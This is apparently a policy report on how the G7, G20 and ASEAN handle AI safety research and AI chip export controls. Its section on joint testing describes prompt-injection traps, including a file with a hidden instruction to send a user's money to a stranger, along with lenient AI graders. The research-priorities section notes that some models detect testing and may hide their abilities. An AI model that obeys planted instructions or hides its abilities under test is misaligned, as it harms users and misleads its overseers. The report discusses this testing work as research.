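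Members' ties to the United States and China seem to have shaped the texts mainly through what members left out. The Philippines and Thailand are US treaty allies, while Cambodia and Laos depend heavily on China. Several members also want advanced American chips, which the US can withhold through its licensing rules. In Hanoi the digital ministers invited "ASEAN Dialogue Partners", a group that includes both the United States and China, to help with money, training and technology, but did not favour either country's approach to AI. Kao was equally careful in Shanghai when describing the American, Chinese and European approaches, although his remarks on working with China were warmer.

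In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026), Phar and Li argue that ASEAN needs more independence. They write that a hotline between Washington and Beijing could help the two powers manage a crisis with each other, but would not protect Southeast Asia from the damage that advanced AI might do there. This is a good argument for giving AI Safe substantial funding and staff. But the region relies on foreign companies for nearly all of its most capable models, and an ASEAN body could examine these closely only if the developers or their governments gave it access.

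## Do any of these agreements produce AI safety research?

A group of governments can support research in four ways: urging others to do it, agreeing on which questions most need answers, pooling data and testing methods, or paying for the work. Urging is very common in texts on AI, probably because it costs nothing.

So far the G7, the G20 and ASEAN have mostly called for AI safety research. Governments test AI models together, but through a separate network that none of the three groups set up. A detailed international list of research priorities also exists, but it comes from scientists and other specialists convened by Singapore.

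### What the texts provide

| | Urging research | Shared priorities | Pooled data and methods | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Hiroshima code; Evian call on minors | A broad list of topics in the Hiroshima code | Support for evaluations of AI's effects on minors; planned talks on comparing risk assessments | None for safety research |
| G20 | Chapel Hill statement | None | None on safety | General advice to fund basic science, with no amount |
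| ASEAN | Expanded guide on generative AI | None yet | A task for ASEAN AI Safe, which has not visibly started | No public budget |

The research clause in the Hiroshima code applies only to developers, and the governments that wrote it took on no research of their own.

The Evian wording looks more like a promise to pool research, but it comes from the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors and covers only that subject. Bitter writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, which reads like an agreement on testing frontier models in general. The leaders' sentence ends with a narrower purpose, "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety", and says only that scientific knowledge "benefits from" these things. Two sentences later, they promise more firmly to work with others "to support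 this research and evaluations". That promise would cover a study of whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves, but not a test of whether the same chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

The G7's closest thing to a shared research tool is the French presidency's "Meta-detector", an open-source program that combines several detectors of AI-generated content so that users can compare their results. It is a French project, and in May 2026 the G7 digital ministers said only that talks between their experts might contribute to it.

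At Chapel Hill, G20 ministers encouraged all members to "advance measurement science for AI". Measurement science includes questions such as whether a model's test score predicts its behaviour in real use, so the phrase could cover safety testing, but the ministers attached no programme to it. When they wrote about evaluation at more length, they meant checking whether AI pilots in public services bring benefits, which would include a health ministry measuring whether a chatbot shortened its waiting lists.

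ASEAN has made a particular body, AI Safe, responsible for research, and CADE lists research coordination among AI Safe's functions. Such coordination would go further than anything the G20 has agreed. But AI Safe is a network with no visible staff or funding, so it cannot coordinate much, and several members have few researchers to contribute.

### Where governments test models together

The joint testing takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes several national AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the new name in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's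 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Dropping "safety" from the name fits the wider change in official language. Members now say their purpose is to strengthen the science of evaluation, partly so that businesses and governments will trust AI enough to use it. The United States also wants its participation to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the American standards agency. The work need not change much, since members can run the same tests under either name, such as testing whether a model can break into a computer.

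The network held its first two joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. It published the results of a third in July 2025, alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

The second test checked whether models' safeguards hold up outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes or for private information, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Another model graded the answers,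 and human annotators reviewed them.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but generally within 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They worked worst against the trick prompts. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

The third test was about agents, which are models that plan and use tools such as email or a file reader to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers two parts of the test. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some of its tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.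 Averaged across languages, the larger of the two models tested passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 percent.

In those figures, an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to get the tools to work, so not every failure means that the agent did harm. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks went wrong because of such execution problems. Some translated tools broke because a name had changed in the task but not in the code. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once.

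Two further models graded the agents' behaviour. On average they disagreed with the human graders on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks, usually by being too lenient. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the grading models classed this as harmless. This disagreement with human graders is probably the most useful finding of the exercise, because developers increasingly use AI to check other AI.

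Britain led the part on cyberattacks. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two other models on 119 tasks from public test sets, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no additional successes. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Bugs in the simulated computers appeared in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do. Two institutes could therefore test the same model in good faith and report quite different results.

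The network has started to turn these lessons into common rules. It completed its first joint guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators and builds on a NIST draft. It advises them to decide what they want to measure before they choose a test, compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample, look for prompts that bring out what a model can really do, and record every change they make.

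The guidance covers automated tests of models, mainly tests of ability, and leaves out most of the harder problems. It excludes agents, red-teaming, the interpretation of results and "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a model would deceive its operators. The members plan to give agents particular attention next.

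The members are not equal partners in this work. The reports on the second and third tests do not list the United States among the participants, although the third used an American adaptation of one of the hacking tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the second test "extractive collaboration". Kenyan experts graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but they did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Kenya had a little more influence in the third test, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them.

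### What connects the network to the three groups

The G7, the G20 and ASEAN are connected to the network mainly through shared members. Five G7 countries and the EU belong to it, while Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU. Eight G20 members belong, but China, India and Brazil do not. Singapore is the only member from ASEAN.

At their Apulia summit in June 2024, five months before the network began, G7 leaders encouraged closer coordination between national institutes. They were supporting an existing idea, because governments had already announced plans for a network at an AI summit in Seoul that May. *PAI's Recommendations for the G7 2025 Summit* (2025), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes companies and researchers, urged G7 members to use and expand the network.

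The most direct link to safety research dates from May 2026, when the G7 digital ministers said they would start discussions with network members and the OECD to make frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. If those talks led to a common method, the G7 could claim some credit for research. But the ministers promised only to start the talks, and they listed "driving adoption of AI" among their aims.

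ASEAN's connection is even looser. In August 2025, Secretary-General Kao said AI Safe was in line with global calls for an international network, according to The Sun Daily's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025). There is no public sign of a formal tie between the two networks, though Singapore could easily provide one.

### Singapore's list of research priorities

More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on which technical problems in AI safety most needed work. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the result as a "living document", and Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026 to update it.

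*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) has contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also took part. No G7 or ASEAN text on AI has support from both American and Chinese developers. The American and Chinese governments both accepted the G20's Chapel Hill statement, but it has no comparable list of contributors.

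The 2025 edition covered three broad areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The new edition adds a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. It also singles out three problems that became more urgent during the year.

- **Misuse.** Researchers need better ways to prevent and withstand cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and biological or chemical attacks that use AI.
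- **Open-weight models.** Users can remove their safeguards, so developers need to test what a model could do after somebody deliberately retrains it for harm.
- **Models that undermine oversight.** Some models can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Tests need to work even then.

This is much more specific than the Hiroshima code. On biological weapons, for example, Casper and Mindermann recommend studying how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, filtering dangerous material out of training data, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

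The contributors took part as individuals, so neither their governments nor their employers have promised to fund any of the work on the list. ASEAN has not adopted the list either. As ASEAN's next chair, Singapore could offer it to AI Safe as a first work plan, although the AI projects Singapore has announced are about increasing the use of AI.

### The standards body proposed at Evian

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI rules and standards at their lunch with G7 leaders, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the most concrete suggestion, a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted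 countries to cooperate against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and reportedly wanted to exclude China from cooperation on model access and chip trade.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, answered two weeks later in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Wheeler thinks the companies mainly want to avoid different rules in every country. He says governments should accept the offer only if they and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them. He argues that a standard with voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion".

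Wheeler's models are the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee, which writes capital rules for banks. He credits G7 leaders with creating the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, but central bank governors from a slightly larger group set it up in 1974. The mistake matters a little because the committee had decades of technical work behind it when leaders needed new rules quickly. National regulators then enforced those rules under their own laws. The EU could enforce AI rules in a similar way through its AI Act, but the American framework for frontier models is voluntary.

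Wheeler also wants standards for more than safety, including fair access to computing power and audits of how companies treat competitors. These may be good ideas, but they would make a model-testing body much more like a market regulator and give companies more reason to resist it.

Two broader calls for cooperation followed. The Paris Call of 9 November covers outside testing but sets no deadlines for it, and neither China nor the United States signed it. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

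### Large forums or small technical groups?

Leaders can supply what a network of institutes cannot, especially money and access to models. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Japanese or Canadian institute cannot simply join those tests. If G7 leaders agreed to share access, or at least results, the other institutes would have much more to work on.

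Leaders could also give test results some official status. An article in *G7 France*, a publication for the Evian summit, proposed that members recognise one another's safety evaluations of AI agents and report incidents through a shared system. A developer that passed a test in London would then not need to repeat it in Ottawa. But mutual recognition only makes sense once the two tests measure the same thing, and the joint exercises showed that even a model's temperature setting can change its score.

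Casper and Mindermann argue for including rivals. They say countries compete over what AI can do but often share an interest in managing its risks, so they can exchange much of this research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so in principle it is the right place for this exchange. However, some of the most important results are also the most dangerous to share. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute supports openness about how evaluators work but would withhold sensitive details of tests on weapons and cyberattacks. Members seem unlikely to share those details with the whole G20.

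The usual argument for small groups is that they act faster. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) argues that only distributed networks can respond to the pace of AI development, and that governments should expand them rather than build one central forum. The institutes' record only partly supports this. They ran three joint tests within about eight months, which no G20 working group has done. They published results on agents in July 2025, but their guidance a year later still didn't cover agents.

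A better argument for specialists is that they can stick to one subject. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Poorer countries have good reasons to put capacity first, but a forum that does the same will spend its effort on training and infrastructure before it tests any models.

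The weakness of small groups is that nobody has to use what they produce. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. Another joint test would not supply those incentives, but governments could, for example by requiring a recognised evaluation for access to public contracts. They could begin without the consent of every G20 member.

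## Who decides which AI chips may be exported, and why is it not these forums?

National governments decide, each under its own law. The US government mostly decides for the most capable AI chips, because US companies design them and US rules apply even when the chips are made or sold abroad. A few other governments, mainly the Dutch and the Japanese, control exports of the machines needed to make such chips.

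The G7, the G20 and ASEAN do not issue export licences or keep a list of controlled goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps one, but since 2022 its members have failed to agree on adding much of the newest chip technology. Governments that wanted controls have written matching national rules instead.

### How a chip control works

American export controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act lets the government regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS lists the controlled goods in numbered entries.

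For AI chips, the most important figure in those entries is "total processing performance". BIS calculates it by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The main threshold is 4,800. A chip below that can still need a licence if it packs a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to get the same computing power.

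Whether a chip needs an export licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups and places China, including Hong Kong, in the group under a US arms embargo. The rules also cover buyers based on where their parent company has its headquarters, so exports to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country may need a licence too.

Officials then decide on the licence. A published policy sets whether they start from approval, start from refusal or judge each case separately, but they keep a lot of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), pressed staff to speed up approvals. BIS does not always write the rules itself. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule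 on remote access, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Finally, under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. This includes the H200, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, even when it is shipped from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to destinations worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule covers nearly all AI chips. Foreign companies generally comply because BIS could cut off their supplies.

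### American chip rules since 2022

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The threshold at the time combined a chip's processing speed with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia lowered the data-exchange speed of an existing chip and sold it in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, adopted the present measure and extended the licence requirement to about forty more countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, to fit under the limit. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them.

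In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and countries under an arms embargo would have remained shut out. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally withdrew most of the rule only on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during those eighteen months which parts still applied.

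Meanwhile, Presidents Trump and Xi have begun to bargain over chip sales to China. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications individually. The United States approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It charges a 25 percent tariff on the chips, which must enter the country on their way from Taiwan to China. It presumably requires this detour because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

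Beijing then held up most of the chips because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under Chinese import licences. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but had stopped shipping them. Kress did not say why the shipments had stopped.

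Congress may now take away some of the president's discretion. In mid-November, after a spy scandal surrounding Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus on limits was growing (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. As of 4 December Congress had not passed the package, and BIS could still license H200 sales case by case.

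None of these changes needed the consent of another government, and none began with a text from the G7, the G20 or ASEAN.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the international body whose purpose comes closest to controlling AI chips. It dates from 1996 and replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc. One COCOM member could block another's sale, but Wassenaar members agree only on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses).

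The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members include every G7 state and fifteen of the nineteen countries in the G20, but not China, Taiwan or any ASEAN state. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that members decide by consensus. Russia has been a member from the beginning, so it can veto changes to the control list, even though many members have applied export controls based on that list to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

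Members of the export control groups made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025). Helder, in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, goes further and writes that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list since 2022. This is a little too strong if it means all additions, because members updated the entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites in 2025, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

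The group discloses very little about these disputes in its public statements. After the first meeting following the invasion, the chair reported only that work on the lists had "progressed" (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes*, 2022). Some members later imposed their own export controls on advanced computing chips, newer chipmaking equipment and quantum technology, which is the clearest sign of what the group had failed to adopt.

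Russia is probably only part of the explanation. Wassenaar members normally revise their control lists once a year, and the lists do not single out a country. The American rules of October 2022 mainly targeted China, and Washington wanted them to take effect before Chinese buyers could stock up. Even without Russia, some members with large sales to China might have resisted such rules.

### Matching rules without a joint text

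Governments can get much of the effect of a common list if the few countries that make a product all restrict its export. This method suits chipmaking equipment well. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Japanese and American companies dominate the equipment for several other steps.

In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment but did not publish its terms. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its national export control list on 23 July. On 1 September the Dutch government began to require licences for certain lithography machines and for certain machines that deposit very thin layers of material on a chip. Both countries' rules require licences for a wide range of destinations without singling out China, and officials can then refuse applications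 to export there.

The Dutch government restricted ASML's exports under American pressure, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. The United States has also offered incentives to cooperate. In September 2024 BIS introduced new controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, but waived the licence requirement for countries that adopted equivalent rules.

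EU law lets other member states adopt a control like the Dutch one without designing their own. Member states notify their national control lists to the Commission, which publishes them together, and any member can then require a licence for goods on another's list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) lists Dutch entries on lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment, and a Finnish entry on AI processors, in the 2026 collection.

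In 2025 the EU went further and put such goods on its common list. The Commission may normally update that list only in line with commitments member states have accepted in the international groups. So in May 2025 all the EU states told the Commission they had accepted additional commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though Wassenaar had not put the items on its own list. The University of Liège (2025) describes these items as risks on which the groups could not agree unanimously but which EU governments endorsed.

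The resulting entries, which form a "500 series", took effect on 15 November 2025. Britain has adopted matching controls, and both sets follow American ones fairly closely, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the next EU update added more advanced chips and equipment for inspecting the patterned plates used in lithography. That update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

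For AI, the equipment entries probably matter more than the chip entries, since Europe makes few of the chips that train large models. A common EU list may also protect smaller members from pressure. American officials can still press the Dutch government, but it no longer has to defend the whole policy alone.

### Why G20 ministers left chips out

The G20 includes both the governments that write the main chip controls and the governments they most want to keep the chips from. China would object to a G20 statement supporting the controls, and the United States to one condemning them. Countries such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia are mainly buyers and would prefer easier access. Leaving the subject out is the only option that doesn't require any member to make a concession.

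The G20 innovation ministers did not mention chips, semiconductors or export controls in their Chapel Hill statement, even in the pillar on supply chains, where they wrote about "sectors of strategic importance". The closest they came was listing "high performance computing" among the things that public services need in order to use AI.

The barriers that the ministers did name, such as slow permits and forced technology transfer, mostly affect companies trying to enter a foreign market, whereas export licensing holds up companies trying to sell out of their home market. The list does include "policies and practices that may affect fair market competition", but that phrase doesn't settle whether export controls count as a barrier, because a Chinese official could apply it to American chip controls and an American official could apply it to Chinese subsidies.

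Washington and Beijing also have a reason to negotiate export controls only with each other, because each can ease a control in return for something it wants. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. China tightened its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each side suspended its measure for a year.

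The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to 10 January 2027 in a notice a few pages long, signed by Kessler alone. The bureau did not have to consult the public first. A G20 commitment would have made such a deal harder, because other members could have demanded an explanation or a share in the benefits.

### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a group without China, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. Ten more signatories joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues put the new total at 24. Taiwan endorsed the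 principles in a separate joint statement, and more than twelve other countries took part as affiliates.

The table shows where the most important suppliers, and the two main targets, have a seat.

| | Part in the AI chip trade | G7 | G20 | Wassenaar | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs most AI chips and writes the main controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Builds the most advanced lithography machines | Through the EU | Through the EU | Yes | Yes |
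| Japan | Makes chipmaking equipment and materials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Makes much of the memory that AI chips need | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Manufactures most advanced AI chips | No | No | No | Endorses the principles |
| China | Main target of the controls | No | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | Target of wide controls since 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Pax Silica is the only one of the four groups that involves all five suppliers and neither target of chip controls. If membership were enough, it would be the natural place to agree on them.

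Its members have not committed to that. The declaration is non-binding and encourages partnership on the "strategic stacks" of the technology supply chain, meaning the layers from minerals and energy through chips to AI models. At the launch, the State Department also listed protecting sensitive technology from countries of concern as an aim, which overlaps with the purpose of export controls. But so far members coordinate supply, and there is no public sign that they keep a common control list or review one another's licences.

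Most of the practical work is about investment and logistics. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, funded with money left over from an American programme to support the chip industry. One planned result is a digital platform that records where shipments of chips and minerals come from, so that trusted goods clear customs faster. A trial is due to start with Panama's ports and customs service, and if it works, the platform could expand to other members.

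The platform might also help with export controls, because a record of where chips came from and where they went would be useful to officials looking for diversion. Kazakhstan makes no advanced chips, but it borders both China and Russia and could matter a great deal as a transit country. It is unclear whether members would use the data this way, and some may have joined for the investment.

### What small groups gain and lose

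Small groups adopt export controls faster, but this advantage shrinks quickly as they grow. BIS filed its November 2026 rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments took about eight months to get from their understanding to the last of the national rules. The EU took almost two years to get from a Commission policy paper in January 2024 to the first 500-series controls. Wassenaar's 42 members have not agreed on comparable entries in more than four years.

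Speed matters because a buyer who expects a ban can stockpile chips before it takes effect. Chips also improve so fast that a threshold can be out of date by the time a large group agrees on it.

The controls lose legitimacy partly as a matter of principle, because the governments that face them had no part in writing them. In July 2026 Beijing called the measures then before Congress a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China had also brought a case against the American chip rules at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Trade law generally forbids limits on exports, except to protect a member's "essential security interests". The United States maintains that each government judges those interests for itself, which leaves a trade court little to decide.

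China's complaint has some merit, although China also uses export controls for leverage, and governments have no general duty to sell technology with military uses to a rival. Objections from friendly countries have probably had more effect. The Diffusion Rule would have limited chip exports to most of the world, including many American partners, and their protests were one reason Washington dropped it.

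Partners may also doubt that the controls have a consistent purpose. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China on security grounds, and then the US licensed Nvidia to sell China the H200 and collected a tariff on the chips. The Dutch could fairly ask why ASML should lose Chinese customers while Nvidia gains them. The Match Act, another bill before Congress, is meant to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones, and allies will have even less say if it passes.

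Coverage is harder to judge. The foreign direct product rule gives American controls legal reach worldwide, so most of the world is covered in law even if only a small group of countries agrees to the controls. But this leaves enforcement to customs officers in countries that never agreed to the rule. An entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list would not solve this completely, because the Arrangement has no members in Southeast Asia, but it would give officials in India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye a control that their own governments had accepted.

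No group of sellers can control exports by Chinese producers. James argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because chips designed in China had already taken much of the market. If Chinese companies start to export these chips in large numbers, buyers refused by Washington could buy from them instead.

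## How has the G7 dealt with export controls on chips and models?

Since 2023, G7 leaders have promised to share information about export controls and to bring their policies closer together where they can. They have never agreed on a common list of chips or models to control, and each member still decides on its own licences. In June 2026, three days before the Evian summit, the United States used this discretion to cut off foreign access to two American AI models, which affected the other members too.

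### The wording from Hiroshima to Evian

In April 2023, six months after the first American chip controls, G7 trade ministers called export controls "a fundamental policy tool" for keeping critical technology out of military use and wanted strong enforcement against evasion, according to WorldECR's *G7 ministers vow to close ranks on export controls, thwart tech ‘coercion’* (2023). G7 leaders repeated the phrase at Hiroshima in May, Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported.

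Hiroshima was the first G7 summit with economic security on its agenda, according to *G7 Hiroshima Summit Session 5 "Economic Resilience and Economic Security" (Summary)* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023). In a separate statement on the subject, the G7 leaders (2023) promised to share information "as appropriate" on the risk that their most advanced technologies would strengthen hostile armies. They said they would take further action where necessary, including on exports, "corresponding to the circumstances of each country". They also wanted to close gaps in their controls on dual-use technology and to align their approaches "where feasible". They did not say which technologies they meant.

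The vagueness probably reflects a disagreement. *G7 2023*, a summary of the summit by the consultancy Brunswick Group, reports that most members feared American proposals on export controls would isolate the G7 and make it look hostile to Beijing. Brunswick counts it as an American success that the leaders recognised "the central role of multilateral export control regimes" in the G7's *Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023). If so, the success was modest, because the regime that covers chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can veto additions to the control list.

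The G7 leaders were more specific in their 2024 Apulia communiqué. They promised to keep assessing the risks of exporting fast-moving dual-use technologies and to promote export controls "where necessary and according to our respective legal frameworks". They also wanted to work out with partners how governments can impose controls quickly. They mentioned quantum technology as an example but not AI chips. Elsewhere in the communiqué they welcomed a new contact group on semiconductors, but gave it only the general task of coordinating on problems that affect the industry.

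A year later, the G7 barely mentioned export controls. Neither the chair's summary from Kananaskis nor the G7 action plan on critical minerals refers to the members' own controls.

| Summit | Members' own controls | Other countries' restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Share information, close gaps and align approaches "where feasible" | Create a platform for responding to economic coercion |
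| Apulia, 2024 | Promote controls under each member's law and study how to impose them quickly | Ask China to refrain from controls, particularly on critical minerals |
| Kananaskis, 2025 (chair's summary and minerals plan) | Not mentioned | Coordinate responses to "deliberate market disruption" in minerals |
| Evian, 2026 (growth statement) | "Deepen exchanges" on weak points in strategic sectors and on "technology leakage" | Ask all countries to avoid "arbitrary" restrictions |

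At Evian, the G7 leaders returned to technology leakage, which had been a heading in the Hiroshima statement, but promised less about it. In their growth statement, they said they would continue to exchange views to identify vulnerabilities in strategic sectors, "including critical technologies". Their aims were to reduce dependence on others, make supply chains more secure and address the risk of technology leakage. They did not list controlled goods, promise to adopt matching rules or mention licences in the statement.

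If Japanese officials discovered that parts for chipmaking machines were reaching a foreign army through a trading company in a third country, they could fulfil the Evian promise by telling the other members. France and Italy would not have to control the same parts, or even check whether their own companies sell to that trader. The Hiroshima wording would at least have given Japan grounds to ask them to close the gap. The leaders have not withdrawn the Hiroshima promise, but they did not repeat it in the growth statement.

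### Opposing other countries' controls

The G7 communiqué from Apulia shows the tension in the members' position most clearly. The leaders called on China to refrain from export controls that could seriously disrupt global supply chains, but promised to promote controls of their own. They also asked China to stop transferring dual-use goods to Russia's defence industry, which would require Beijing to restrict more of its exports.

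The members justify this mainly by their controls' purpose and narrow scope. At Hiroshima they wrote that they would control only a "clearly defined, narrow set of sensitive technologies" that matter for security, without unduly affecting other trade. At Apulia they added that they were not trying to harm China or hold back its economic development. They treat restrictions on minerals differently, and G7 finance ministers have since expressed concern about "non-market policies" in mineral supply chains, including export controls, according to The Deep Dive (2026).

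This distinction has some merit. A shortage of rare-earth magnets can stop a car factory with no military ties, whereas the chip rules apply only above a set level of performance. But advanced AI chips are also general-purpose goods, and most buyers want them for ordinary business. China can reply that its controls protect its security in the same way, because rare earths go into missiles and fighter aircraft.

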